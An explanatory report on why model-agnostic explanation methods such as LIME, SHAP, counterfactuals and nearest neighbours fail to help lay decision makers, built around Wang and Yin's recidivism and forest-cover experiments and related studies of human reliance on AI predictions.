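# Why model-agnostic explanations fail to help lay decision makers on tasks outside their expertise

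## What these explanation methods are and what it means for one to help

In AI-assisted decision making, a person looks at a case and a machine-learning model's prediction about it, and then decides. For example, a loan officer may see a forecast of default before deciding whether to approve a loan, and a judge may see an estimate of whether a defendant will reoffend. Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, describe an arrangement in which the person can follow or ignore the prediction. Designers often prefer this to full automation in fields such as healthcare and criminal justice, for safety, ethical and legal reasons.

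The arrangement helps only if the person can tell good predictions from bad ones, which is hard to do from the prediction alone. Developers therefore often attach an explanation of why the model gave its answer. Many explanations come from model-agnostic methods, which use only the model's inputs and outputs. *Are Explanations Helpful?* (Wang and Yin, 2021) tested four kinds of explanation on two tasks, predicting whether a defendant would reoffend and predicting which trees cover a patch of forest. Participants knew little about the forest task, and many of the explanations brought none of the benefits the researchers were looking for on it. The follow-up, *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2022), had a similar result.

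A lay decision maker must decide a case in a field where they have no training or experience. Explanations may fail to help them because unfamiliar explanations take too much effort to read, or because they overfill working memory (the small store in which people hold information while they reason). Lay decision makers may also have no reasons of their own to compare with the prediction. Which of these causes seems most likely depends partly on what the explanations contain and on what counts as help.

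### Explaining a model from the outside

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) wanted a method that could explain any model. Such a method treats the model as a black box, feeding it inputs and recording its outputs without using the model's internal workings. Engineers can therefore keep using the method when they swap one model for another, and can compare quite different models on the same terms.

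Most people would get little use from seeing inside a model anyway. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from three facts about each student. Even that network had 941 adjustable weights, and large ones have many millions. But an explanation made without looking inside is a second, simpler account of the model, and it can be wrong about the model. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that when a model behaves erratically even among near-identical cases, their own method may be unable to give a faithful explanation.

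An invented example makes the four kinds easier to compare. A patch of forest lies at 3,100 metres, on a slope of 12 degrees, 250 metres from the nearest stream. A model estimates a probability of 0.64 that the main tree there is either spruce or fir. Because this is above the cutoff of 0.5, the model predicts "spruce or fir".

### Feature importance and feature contribution

A feature is one of the model's inputs, here elevation, slope or distance to water. A feature importance explanation shows how much each feature matters to the model overall. One common method is to shuffle the elevations among all the patches in a data set, run the scrambled patches through the model, and count how many extra mistakes it makes. The resulting chart might give elevation 70 percent of the total importance, distance to water 18 percent and slope 12 percent. The chart would be the same for every patch. It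 shows that the model relies on elevation, but not whether 3,100 metres counts for or against spruce.

A feature contribution explanation shows how far, and in which direction, each input pushed the prediction for a single patch. Contribution can differ from importance, since a feature that matters a great deal across the whole data set may hardly matter in a particular case, and vice versa. The literature uses these terms inconsistently. For example, *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) uses "feature importance" for what this report calls contributions.

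Lundberg and Lee showed that six existing methods share one additive form:

$$g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i z'_i$$

$M$ is the number of features. Each $z'_i$ is 1 when feature $i$ is present and 0 when it is absent, $\phi_i$ is that feature's contribution, and $\phi_0$ is the baseline, the output one would expect knowing nothing about the case. Suppose the model's average output over all patches is 0.35. If elevation contributes +0.30, distance to water −0.05 and slope +0.04, then for this patch

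$$0.35 + 0.30 - 0.05 + 0.04 = 0.64$$

The reader usually sees these numbers as bars, with elevation stretching far to the right and distance to water poking slightly to the left.

Two methods supply most such charts. LIME, from Ribeiro and colleagues, makes many altered copies of the case by switching features on and off, asks the model for its output on each copy, and fits a simple linear formula to the answers, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. In symbols, it looks for the simple model $g$ that minimises

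$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \sum_{z, z'} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2$$

where $f$ is the model under explanation, $z$ is an altered copy and $z'$ its on-off description, $\pi_x(z)$ is the weight for closeness to the original case $x$, and $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty for complexity. In practice the penalty is a cap on how many features the explanation may mention. Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate it with a patient whom a model has diagnosed with flu. Sneezing and headache count towards the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue counts against it, and a doctor who sees this can judge whether to believe the model. The authors remark that people usually have prior knowledge of the field, and can use it to accept or reject a prediction once they understand the reasoning. For a doctor that seems fair. It is exactly what a lay decision maker lacks.

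SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee, takes its rule for dividing the credit from the Shapley value in game theory:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

$F$ is the full set of features, and $v(S)$ is the model's expected output given only the features in $S$. The formula amounts to revealing the features one at a time, noting how much each one changes the expected output, and averaging those changes over every possible order. Suppose the expected output is 0.35 with no features known, 0.61 with only elevation, 0.26 with only distance to water, and 0.60 with both. Elevation then adds 0.26 when it comes before distance to water and 0.34 when it comes after. Each case covers three of the six possible orders, so if slope adds 0.04 wherever it comes, elevation's contribution is the average, 0.30. Distance to water likewise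 contributes −0.05, the average of −0.09 when it comes before elevation and −0.01 when it comes after.

Lundberg and Lee proved that, given a definition of what it means for a feature to be absent, this is the only additive division with three properties: the contributions add up to the model's output, a missing feature contributes zero, and if the model changes so that a feature counts for more, that feature's contribution doesn't fall. LIME with its usual settings can violate the first or third property, so the contributions in a LIME chart for the patch may not add up to exactly 0.64.

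The numbers are less solid than they look. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that no such method is free of assumptions, and two of them matter for the forest patch. The first is the baseline. If the comparison group were high mountain patches with an average output of 0.60, the three contributions would have to add up to 0.04, and elevation's contribution could shrink by most of its size with no change in the prediction. The second is what "absent" means. An analyst can fill in an absent feature with values from random patches, or only with values from patches that resemble this one in the features already known. The two choices agree only when the features are independent of one another, which elevation and slope rarely are. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Krishna and colleagues, who ran six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation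 below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. These methods generally give associations relative to whatever comparison group the analyst picked, so the +0.30 does not estimate how altitude affects trees.

### Similar cases and small changes

A nearest-neighbour explanation shows the past cases most similar to the present one. For the patch, that might be three surveyed patches between 3,050 and 3,150 metres with similar slopes and streams nearby, two covered by spruce or fir and one by lodgepole pine. The method needs a store of past cases and a measure of distance between them. Someone has to decide how many metres of elevation count as much as one degree of slope, and that choice affects which neighbours appear. The explanation reveals little about the model, because the neighbours could be the same whichever model made the prediction. But it gives a newcomer facts about actual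 forests, which the other three kinds of explanation do not.

A counterfactual explanation shows a small change to the inputs that would have changed the prediction. In the example of Wachter and colleagues, a bank turns down an applicant who earns £30,000 and explains that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. In its plainest form, the task is to find the altered case $x'$ that lies closest to the real case $x$ and lands on the other side of the decision. Wachter and colleagues write it as

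$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda}\; \lambda\,\bigl(f(x') - y'\bigr)^2 + d(x, x'), \qquad d(x, x') = \sum_{k} \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

where $y'$ is the output one wants instead. Raising $\lambda$ forces the search to reach that output, and $d$ keeps the altered case near the original. $\mathrm{MAD}_k$, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance of feature $k$ from its median, so a change counts as small if the feature varies a lot anyway. If elevations typically stray 200 metres from the median and slopes 5 degrees, then lowering the patch by 150 metres costs 0.75, while tilting it by another 10 degrees costs 2. Should both changes flip the answer, the search prefers the elevation, and the reader learns that at 2,950 metres the model would have predicted some other tree.

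There may be several such changes, and some of them may be nonsense. In early runs on the law-school data, Wachter and colleagues got counterfactual students with fractional and negative values for race, which the data recorded as 0 or 1. When they held race to those two values, one student needed a grade-point average of 8.4. Better distance measures removed much of this. (Their search also used an optimiser that relies on the model's gradients, which is a peek inside the box; a search by trial and error gets by without one.)

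Wachter and colleagues had in mind someone affected by a decision who wants to contest it or get a better result next time. The applicant can look for a better-paid job, but someone classifying a patch of forest has no use for advice on changing its elevation. They need to know whether "spruce or fir" is correct, and knowing where the model's answer changes helps only if they have some idea of where it should change.

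### What counts as help

According to Wang and Yin, a good explanation should improve people's understanding of the model, help them recognise when the model is uncertain, and support calibrated trust, meaning trust that rises and falls with how likely the model is to be right. Other researchers judge explanations by how people use the model's prediction or by whether their decisions improve. An explanation can meet one of these criteria without meeting the others.

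A fairly strict test of understanding is whether people can predict a model's output on new cases. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, gave people this test before and after they saw explanations, using equal numbers of cases that the model got right and wrong so that knowing the true answer gave no advantage. On income data, LIME explanations raised accuracy by about 11 percentage points, from an average of roughly 71 percent, with a margin of error of about 9 points. On film reviews, the gain was 1 point, well within the margin of error. Participants also rated how well the explanations revealed the model's reasons, but these ratings did not predict how much an explanation helped, so asking people whether they understand is evidently a poor substitute for testing them. The test covers only understanding of the model, so someone could pass it for the forest model without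 knowing what grows at 3,100 metres.

Recognising uncertainty means noticing that a prediction with a probability of 0.64 could easily be wrong. If the model's probabilities are accurate, predictions at that level are wrong about 36 times in 100, compared with 3 times in 100 at 0.97. Readers can work out the probability from a contribution chart by adding up the bars, but they can't get it from a feature importance chart, which is identical for both patches.

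Trust is an attitude, while reliance is a behavior. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), which reviews 22 experiments, points out that someone may have little trust in a system and still have to rely on it. Overreliance is accepting a wrong prediction, and underreliance is rejecting a correct one. Reliance is appropriate when a person accepts correct predictions and rejects wrong ones.

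The most common measure was the accuracy of the final decisions, used in 16 of the 22 experiments reviewed. Accuracy matters, but an average can hide a lot. Suppose a model is right on 80 of 100 forest patches and wrong on 20, and three groups of people use it to help them decide about all 100. The question is yes or no, so rejecting a wrong prediction gives the right answer.

| Group | Right predictions accepted (of 80) | Wrong predictions rejected (of 20) | Correct decisions (of 100) | Overreliance | Underreliance |
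|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 56 | 10 | 66 | 50% | 30% |
| Explanation A | 72 | 4 | 76 | 80% | 10% |
| Explanation B | 60 | 16 | 76 | 20% | 25% |

Both explanations raise accuracy by ten points. Explanation B makes people better at telling the model's right predictions from its wrong ones. Explanation A mostly makes them accept more predictions, including 16 of the model's 20 mistakes, up from 10. Someone who copied the model every time would exercise no judgment but still get 80 patches right, more than any of the three groups.

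The pattern of explanation A appears in real experiments. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, had 240 people judge the prices of used cars with a model that was right 75 percent of the time. Written explanations made people's decisions more accurate by getting them to follow the model more, whether or not it was right. Because the model was usually right, following it more was enough to raise average accuracy.

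Some researchers now use a finer measure, which Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023. As in Wang and Yin's procedure, the person answers before seeing the model's prediction. Researchers then calculate how often people switched when they were wrong at first and the model was right, and how often they kept their answer when they were right at first and the model was wrong. This leaves out cases where the two agreed from the start, since going along with the model then reveals little. The results are harder to interpret for lay decision makers. If their first answer about a forest patch is close to a coin toss, keeping a correct answer despite a wrong prediction could be luck or stubbornness as easily as judgment.

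People who see a model's prediction and an explanation may do better than people working alone simply because the model is good. Testing whether the explanation helped therefore requires a comparison with people who saw only the prediction. Mishra and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that made this comparison and found that AI assistance improved performance, but adding explanations did not improve it further.

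### Which expertise, and who measured it

"Lay" can mean lacking domain expertise or lacking AI literacy. Domain expertise is knowledge of the subject of the decision, such as forests. AI literacy is knowledge of how models work and how to interpret their output. A data scientist may read a contribution chart easily without knowing whether spruce grows at 3,100 metres, while a forester may know that but not understand the chart.

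In *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) separate knowledge of machine learning, knowledge of the data's subject, and knowledge of the wider setting in which people use the system. They object to ranking people on a single scale from novice to expert. Within each area, they distinguish between formal knowledge learned from textbooks, instrumental knowledge of how to apply it, and personal knowledge gained from experience. Someone who grew up among spruce forests but never studied botany has personal knowledge that might help them on the forest task. Suresh and colleagues also doubt that the areas are fully separate, citing interviews in which medical staff applied what they knew from other clinical tools, including the expectation that a model's output would sometimes be wrong.

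The difference matters for explaining a failure. A lesson in charts should fix the problem if people cannot read the chart. It will not help if they can read the chart but cannot tell whether elevation should count for spruce, because then they need to learn about trees. Hase and Bansal admitted only students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, because their explanations relied on ideas such as conditional probability. Wang and Yin's entry survey asked separately about familiarity with the task, technical literacy and knowledge of algorithms, so in principle their data can separate a lack of task knowledge from a lack of technical knowledge.

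People's reported knowledge of a subject may differ from their actual knowledge. Wang and Yin chose their tasks partly because 83 percent of participants in a pilot study reported more prior knowledge of reoffending than of forest cover. *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* carefully refers to tasks on which people "perceive themselves" as having different levels of expertise. Raees and Papangelis, who found novices in 20 of their 22 experiments, note that researchers mostly measure expertise through self-reports.

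Most adults have opinions about crime, if only from the news, but that doesn't mean they can predict who will reoffend. So people feel informed about the better-known task in these experiments, whether or not they are. Feeling informed could still make a difference, because people with views about crime can compare them with the model's reasons, even if those views are mistaken. Most participants probably had no views about spruce and fir to compare.

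## Wang and Yin's experiments on recidivism and forest cover

Experiments before 2021 had produced mixed results on whether explanations help people use a model's predictions. They were hard to compare because they used different explanations on different tasks, and few measured everything an explanation ought to do. Wang and Yin tested four kinds of explanation with the same procedure on two tasks. They judged each by whether it improved people's understanding of the model, made them aware of its uncertainty, and helped them calibrate their trust in it.

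### Tasks and procedure

Participants on the recidivism task predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and those on the forest task predicted whether the main trees in an area were spruce or fir. The contrast in expertise is based on the pilot study, in which most participants reported knowing more about recidivism than about forest cover, though about one in six did not. These answers only rank the two subjects, so someone who reported knowing more about recidivism could still know very little about it.

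The main experiments had 782 participants for the recidivism task and 561 for the forest cover task. Wang and Yin randomly assigned the participants in each task to one of five groups. The control group saw only the model's predictions, while the other four groups each also saw one of the four kinds of explanation.

Each participant filled in a survey about their background, worked through a tutorial, judged 32 cases, and then filled in a second survey. For each case, they gave a first answer, saw the model's prediction (with an explanation, unless they were in the control group), and gave a final answer. The model's confidence was high for some cases and low for others.

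Participants had to commit to a first answer before they saw the explanation. They probably had a reason for their answer about a defendant, such as a long criminal record, but may have guessed about a forest patch. People at work often see the prediction straight away, so participants may have thought more independently in this procedure than they would on the job.

### Measuring the three properties

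Wang and Yin's closing survey tested participants' understanding with questions that had right answers, and also asked them how well they thought they understood. Hase and Bansal's results suggest that the questions with right answers are better evidence of understanding.

The mix of confident and unconfident predictions makes it possible to study awareness of uncertainty. A simple measure would be

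$$U = P(\text{accept} \mid \text{high confidence}) - P(\text{accept} \mid \text{low confidence})$$

If an explanation helps people recognise uncertainty, $U$ should be larger in the group that saw it than in the control group.

Wang and Yin distinguished appropriate trust from overtrust and undertrust. When researchers infer trust from behavior, these amount to appropriate reliance, overreliance and underreliance.

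Recognising uncertainty takes people only part of the way to calibrated trust. Suppose the model's confidence is high on 16 of the 32 cases, and 14 of those predictions are right. Its confidence is low on the other 16, and 10 of those are right. The table compares four ways of using its predictions.

| Strategy | Right predictions accepted (of 24) | Wrong predictions accepted (of 8) | Correct decisions (of 32) |
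|---|---|---|---|
| Accept three quarters, whatever the confidence | 18 | 6 | 20 |
| Accept all confident predictions and half of the rest | 19 | 5 | 22 |
| Accept only confident predictions | 14 | 2 | 20 |
| Accept everything | 24 | 8 | 24 |

None of these strategies requires any knowledge of forests. Accepting only confident predictions avoids six of the eight mistakes, but it also rejects ten correct predictions, because even the unsure ones are usually right. To avoid the mistakes without rejecting correct ones, a person needs information that the model's confidence doesn't contain, and domain expertise is the obvious source.

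### Which explanations could reveal uncertainty at all

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) argues that an explanation meant to calibrate trust in single predictions should change with each prediction's uncertainty. A feature importance chart cannot do this because it never changes. If it fails to make people aware of uncertainty, the cause is the chart itself, and it would fail with foresters too.

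The other three kinds of explanation give some information about uncertainty, but people need different knowledge to extract it from each. Adding up the bars of a contribution chart takes no knowledge of trees, but *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* speculates that people without training in machine learning may not realise they can do it. With nearest neighbours, people can count how many similar patches have each type of tree. If two of three have spruce or fir and one has lodgepole pine, the case looks less than certain.

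A model's uncertainty is harder to see in a counterfactual. If a small change would flip the prediction, the model is close to its cutoff and therefore unsure, but the reader has to know what counts as small. Most people would guess that one fewer past offence is a small change to a defendant's record, while far fewer could say whether 150 metres of elevation is a small change to a patch of forest. So a lay decision maker who understands what a counterfactual is may still miss the uncertainty because they don't know enough about the subject.

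Designers can avoid the problem by showing the model's confidence directly. *Exploring Effectiveness of Explanations for Appropriate Trust* (2022) uses Wang and Yin's three properties to guide the design of an AI agent that helps people estimate the calories in food. The agent shows confidence scores with its explanations.

### What they found

On recidivism, feature contribution satisfied more of the three properties than the other kinds of explanation. Counterfactuals did not seem to improve calibrated trust, which Wang and Yin highlighted because researchers often regard counterfactuals as close to the way people explain decisions to one another. The result is less surprising given that a counterfactual shows where the model's answer would change, and a model has such a point whether its prediction is right or wrong.

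On forest cover, many of the explanations satisfied none of the three properties, though some may have satisfied at least one. The contrast with recidivism was still large enough for Wang and Yin to conclude that the effects of explanations differ greatly between tasks on which people have different levels of expertise. They also urged researchers to report the context of their results, and asked whether designers should choose the type of explanation to suit its purpose.

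Explanations may not help even on a familiar task. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2021) also used recidivism, along with a task based on census data. Participants worked alone, with a model's prediction, or with a prediction and an "anchor" explanation, a short rule giving conditions sufficient for that prediction. Predictions tended to make decisions more accurate, but there was no conclusive evidence that explanations had a meaningful effect. Participants could tell to some extent when the model was right, and the explanations did not significantly change this.

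That does not contradict Wang and Yin, since *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* used a different kind of explanation and mainly measured the accuracy of decisions. But it suggests that the success on recidivism was due more to feature contribution than to explanations in general.

### The third experiment

The 2022 journal version, *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, reported three experiments and added a more complex model. Feature contribution might have done well in 2021 only because the model was easy to explain. In a simple additive model, an extra 100 metres of elevation has the same effect on every prediction, so a reader who studies one contribution chart learns something about the next case. In a complex model, the effect of elevation may depend on slope or distance to water, and what the reader learned from one patch may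 mislead them about another.

The new experiment is evidence against this. On tasks people knew more about, feature contribution still satisfied more of the properties when the model was complex. Many explanations again satisfied none of them on tasks people knew little about.

However, if each of the three experiments uses one task and one model, they can cover only three of the four combinations of task and model complexity. The finding about complexity concerns the familiar kind of task, so it makes the success there more convincing but doesn't explain the failure on forest cover. Complexity is unlikely to have caused that failure, which had already appeared in 2021, before the experiments included the more complex model.

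### How much weight the null result can bear

When researchers report that an explanation "does not satisfy" a property in an experiment like this, they usually mean that they did not find a statistically reliable improvement over the control group. There may be no improvement, or the experiment may have been too small to detect it. The forest experiment was the smaller of the two, with about 112 people per group compared with about 156 for recidivism, if participants were spread evenly.

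The standard error of a difference between two groups of size $n$ is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sigma \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the outcome across people. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an improvement at the usual 5 percent significance level, the true improvement must be about 2.8 times the standard error. Suppose the outcome is the share of correct predictions that each person accepts, and $\sigma$ is 15 percentage points. The recidivism experiment could then reliably detect an improvement of 4.8 points, while the forest experiment would need 5.6.

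This seemingly minor difference can produce a misleading pattern. If an explanation improved acceptance by 4.8 points on both tasks, so that expertise made no difference, the recidivism experiment would detect the improvement 80 percent of the time and the forest experiment 66 percent of the time. The chance of a significant result on recidivism and a null result on forest cover would be $0.80 \times 0.34$, or 27 percent. The chance of the opposite pattern would be 13 percent.

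Bad luck is a less plausible cause of failure when an explanation fails on all three properties. If the explanation truly improved each of them by the same 4.8 points and the three tests were independent, the forest experiment would miss all three improvements only 4 percent of the time ($0.34^3$). The true figure is higher because the same people supply the data for all three tests, so the tests are not independent. All four explanations also share one control group, so they would all look poor if that group happened to do unusually well. Even so, several explanations failing on several measures is much better evidence of a real failure than a single null result. The effects could still be small rather than zero.

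A claim about expertise also requires comparing the size of an explanation's effect in the recidivism task with the size of its effect in the forest cover task. It isn't enough to find that one effect is significant and the other isn't. This comparison takes more data than testing either effect alone, because it includes the uncertainty from both experiments. If the explanation improved acceptance by 4.8 points on recidivism and by nothing on forest cover, groups of this size would show a significant difference between the two effects only about 44 percent of the time.

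### Two tasks differ in more than familiarity

Suppose the effects on the two tasks really do differ. Random assignment allows a causal conclusion within each task. For explanation $e$ on task $t$, the experiment estimates

$$\tau_{t,e} = E[Y \mid t, e] - E[Y \mid t, \text{control}]$$

where $Y$ is the outcome, such as a score for understanding. But nobody randomly assigned expertise. Wang and Yin varied it by changing the task, and everything else about the task changed as well. The difference between $\tau_{\text{recidivism},e}$ and $\tau_{\text{forest},e}$ could come from any of those changes.

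Vocabulary is one of them. Data on forests often include measurements such as aspect (the direction a slope faces) and hillshade (how brightly the sun lights it at a given hour). Many people would have to learn these words before they could read a chart that uses them. Not knowing them is a lack of domain knowledge in one sense, but a glossary might fix it.

The tasks may also differ in how often people follow the model without any explanation. Someone who knows nothing about forests has good reason to defer to it. If the control group accepted 92 percent of correct predictions on forest cover but only 70 percent on recidivism, an explanation could add 10 points only on recidivism. The same explanation could then appear to reduce underreliance on one task and not the other. Lack of expertise would still contribute to this difference, but the explanation itself might be working well.

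If one model is right more often than the other, its participants see fewer mistakes, and the experiment measures their overreliance less precisely. With eight wrong predictions among 32 cases, a person's overreliance can only change in steps of 12.5 percentage points, and with four the steps grow to 25. One model's behavior may also be more obvious than the other's. If elevation alone determines most forest cover predictions, people in the control group could learn the pattern just by seeing 32 predictions, and participants would have less to learn from an explanation.

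People also care more about predicting whether someone will commit another crime than about labelling trees. The prediction has more moral weight, even in an online experiment where it doesn't affect any defendants. Participants may therefore have read the explanations about defendants more carefully, which would look exactly like an effect of expertise.

Wang and Yin's opening survey asked about familiarity with the task, so one could compare people who know more and less about forests while they work on the same cases with the same model. This would be only a partial remedy, because there would probably be few knowledgeable people, and they might differ in other ways, such as having more scientific education. *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2023) used a more direct approach, teaching some participants and not others how to tell butterflies apart.

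These problems matter little to a designer, because the experiments still give good reason to doubt that an explanation which works on one task will work on another, and a designer can act on that without knowing the cause. The problems are much more serious for the claim that lack of expertise caused the failure. That claim is plausible, but a comparison of two tasks cannot establish it. *Explaining Classifications to Non Experts* (2022) gives it some support, having found that people are less sure which classifications are correct when the material is unfamiliar.

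### Three conjectures about the failure

If lack of expertise did cause the failure on forest cover, it could have done so in at least three ways.

One possibility is that people don't read the explanations properly. Reading a chart of unfamiliar features, such as hillshade, takes effort, and participants have more cases to complete and can't be sure the chart will help. They may look at the prediction and ignore the chart. On this account, the information is useful and people could understand it, but they don't think it is worth the effort.

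Another possible reason is that people try to read the explanations but run out of working memory. To use a contribution chart, they have to keep in mind several features, the direction and size of each one's effect, and the details of the case. Someone who knows about crime can combine a defendant's youth and long record into a single idea, "high risk", but someone who knows nothing about forests has to remember elevation, slope and distance to water separately.

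It is also possible that people read and understand the explanations but have no reasoning of their own to compare them with. If a chart shows that an elevation of 3,100 metres counted strongly towards spruce, a lay decision maker can note this but cannot judge whether it should have.

These conjectures are compatible, and all three predict that explanations will fail to calibrate trust on the forest task. Their predictions about the other two properties differ.

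| Conjecture | Understanding of the model | Awareness of uncertainty | Calibrated trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too much effort to read | Little or no improvement | Little or no improvement | Little or no improvement |
| Too much for working memory | Less improvement as features multiply | Little improvement where people must add up bars | Little or no improvement |
| No own rationale to compare | Can improve | Can improve with contributions or neighbours | Little improvement beyond what awareness of uncertainty brings |

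The forest result is therefore hard to explain by a missing rationale alone. Many explanations improved neither people's trust in the model nor their understanding of it. People can learn from a chart that the model relies on elevation without having views about spruce or agreeing with the model. If they did not learn even this, they probably had trouble earlier, when reading the explanation or trying to remember it.

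One could reply that prior beliefs may help people learn what a model does, because a fact that confirms or contradicts an opinion is easier to remember than one that does neither. Lay people already have opinions about whether young defendants are riskier, but not about whether spruce is more likely at 3,100 metres. This reply seems right, but if the missing rationale causes poor memory, the two conjectures are hard to separate.

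The outcomes that Wang and Yin measured are not enough to show which account is right. To tell whether people skipped the explanations, researchers could measure how long people looked at them, or test whether paying for correct answers made a difference. To test the memory account, they could vary the number of features on the screen while keeping the task and the model the same. To test the missing-rationale account, they could ask people for their reasons before showing them an explanation, then check whether explanations help more when people have reasons to give. *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) came close to this last test by having participants rate how well the explanations matched their own rationale, but only at the end of the study.

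## The effort of reading an unfamiliar explanation

According to the effort conjecture, an explanation with unfamiliar terms such as "hillshade" takes more effort to read, so people skim or ignore it, and an explanation they haven't read cannot improve their decisions.

Paying people more for correct answers should help if they are merely unwilling to read an unfamiliar explanation, but it should help much less if they have run out of working memory.

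### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) develop this idea most fully in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, where they argue that overreliance is a choice rather than a fixed flaw in human thinking. People weigh, often without noticing, what they would gain from engaging with a task against the effort it would take. If it would take too much effort, they accept the prediction. An explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes the prediction easier to check.

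Vasconcelos and colleagues think the effort of checking explanations could account for some earlier null results. In one experiment, people estimated the calories in a photograph of a meal, and the explanation listed the ingredients. Checking the explanation meant estimating the calories in each ingredient and adding them up, which is about as much work as the original task.

A simple way to write the condition is that a person checks a prediction when

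$$B\,\bigl[\,q\,d - (1-q)\,r\,\bigr] > c$$

where $B$ is the value of a correct answer, $q$ is the chance that the prediction is wrong, and $c$ is the cost of checking. When the prediction is wrong, checking leads to the correct answer with probability $d$. When it is right, checking leads the person to reject it anyway with probability $r$. The bracket is the improvement in accuracy over simply accepting the prediction.

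The effort conjecture is about $c$, but a lack of domain expertise also affects $d$ and $r$. Suppose a forest model is wrong on 20 percent of patches, and a lay decision maker who reads the chart corrects half of its mistakes but also rejects 15 percent of its correct predictions. The bracket is $0.2 \times 0.5 - 0.8 \times 0.15 = -0.02$. Checking would make this person 2 percentage points less accurate even if it took no effort, and a larger reward for correct answers would not change that. So people may ignore an explanation because reading it is tiring, or because they suspect they couldn't use it well.

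### Five studies with mazes

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account on 731 people, using some groups' data in more than one study. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was usually right about 80 percent of the time. In some conditions it also explained its suggestion by highlighting a path through the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

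The first study varied the size of the maze. Without explanations, people accepted more wrong suggestions on medium mazes (25 by 25 squares) than on easy ones (10 by 10). Highlighted paths made no clear difference on either size, but they reduced overreliance and improved accuracy on hard mazes (50 by 50), where following a highlighted line is much faster than searching for the exit unaided.

The second study made the explanation harder to use. Instead of a highlighted path, some people got written directions ("left, up, right" and so on), which they had to trace through the maze themselves. They accepted more wrong suggestions than people who saw the highlighted path, and about as many as people with no explanation. The content was essentially the same, so the format seems to have removed the benefit. (Everyone who got written directions joined after the highlighted-path group had finished,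 so the researchers did not assign people to these two groups at random.)

In a small exploratory study, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion. People evidently reject an AI's answer when the mistake is obvious.

In the fourth study, each of the 114 participants earned one cent per correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. The AI was wrong on about a quarter of the mazes, so a participant who checked its answers and corrected every mistake would earn an average of 12.5 cents more per maze at the higher rate, but only a quarter of a cent more at the lower rate. Participants overrelied on the AI less at the higher rate.

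The final study measured how much people would give up to avoid effort. Participants chose between doing a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and doing one with an explanation as well for fewer credits. The lower offer changed after each of five choices to approach the amount at which the two options seemed equally good. On medium mazes, people gave up about 19 more credits for highlighted paths than for written directions. That was worth slightly less than two cents, but it shows that they noticed which explanation took less effort and would give up some pay to get it.

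Together, the studies are good evidence that the effort of checking affects how often people check, but weaker evidence that people skip explanations they could have used. Written directions are tedious, but they also require people to remember their place in a list while following a maze, so limited working memory could be the problem. The pay study avoids this difficulty because higher pay doesn't increase working memory. However, its comparison of high and low pay combined people with and without explanations, so the higher rate may have made people search the maze more carefully rather than study the explanation.

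If reluctance to make an effort is the obstacle, it should affect people who enjoy hard thinking less. Psychologists measure this trait, called need for cognition, with a short questionnaire. Vasconcelos and colleagues expected the trait to change the effect of explanations on hard mazes, but found no evidence that it did. In an exploratory analysis of medium mazes, explanations made less difference to people with higher scores, perhaps because they were already checking the suggestions themselves.

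### Mazes and missing knowledge

Vasconcelos and colleagues chose mazes partly because solving them takes no domain expertise. That suits a study of effort, but it makes the results harder to apply to lay decision makers.

Anyone patient enough can check a highlighted path. If it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, the suggestion is right, and if it crosses a wall, the path is invalid. In the formula, $d$ is high and $r$ is close to zero. People can't check a contribution chart for a forest patch this way. The chart may show that elevation pushed the prediction strongly towards spruce or fir, but it could show this whether the prediction was correct or mistaken. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that people can't necessarily tell from explanations such as SHAP whether a prediction is true.

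Mazes and the forest task are also hard for different reasons. A large maze is hard because the search is long, and an explanation can shorten it. The forest task is hard for most people because they don't know what grows where, and they need that knowledge to use the chart. If the forest task were hard in the same way as a maze, explanations should have helped more on forest cover than on recidivism, provided that people found forest cover harder. Wang and Yin found that explanations helped more on recidivism. This result is consistent with the cost-benefit account if the forest explanations did little to make checking easier, but then the main problem may be that they lacked content people could use, rather than that they took effort to read.

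Reading explanations takes time and effort for experts too. Vasconcelos and colleagues mention a study in which clinicians had no time to read feature-based explanations for individual patients and asked instead for evidence of the tool's clinical validation.

### Measuring cognitive load

To test whether unfamiliar explanations take a lot of effort to read, researchers need to measure cognitive load, the demand that a task places on a person's limited mental resources. They usually ask people to rate it themselves. Some studies use a single question, such as how difficult a task was on a scale from 1 to 7. Others use the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire about mental demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and other burdens. Researchers can also time people or record their eye movements or brain activity.

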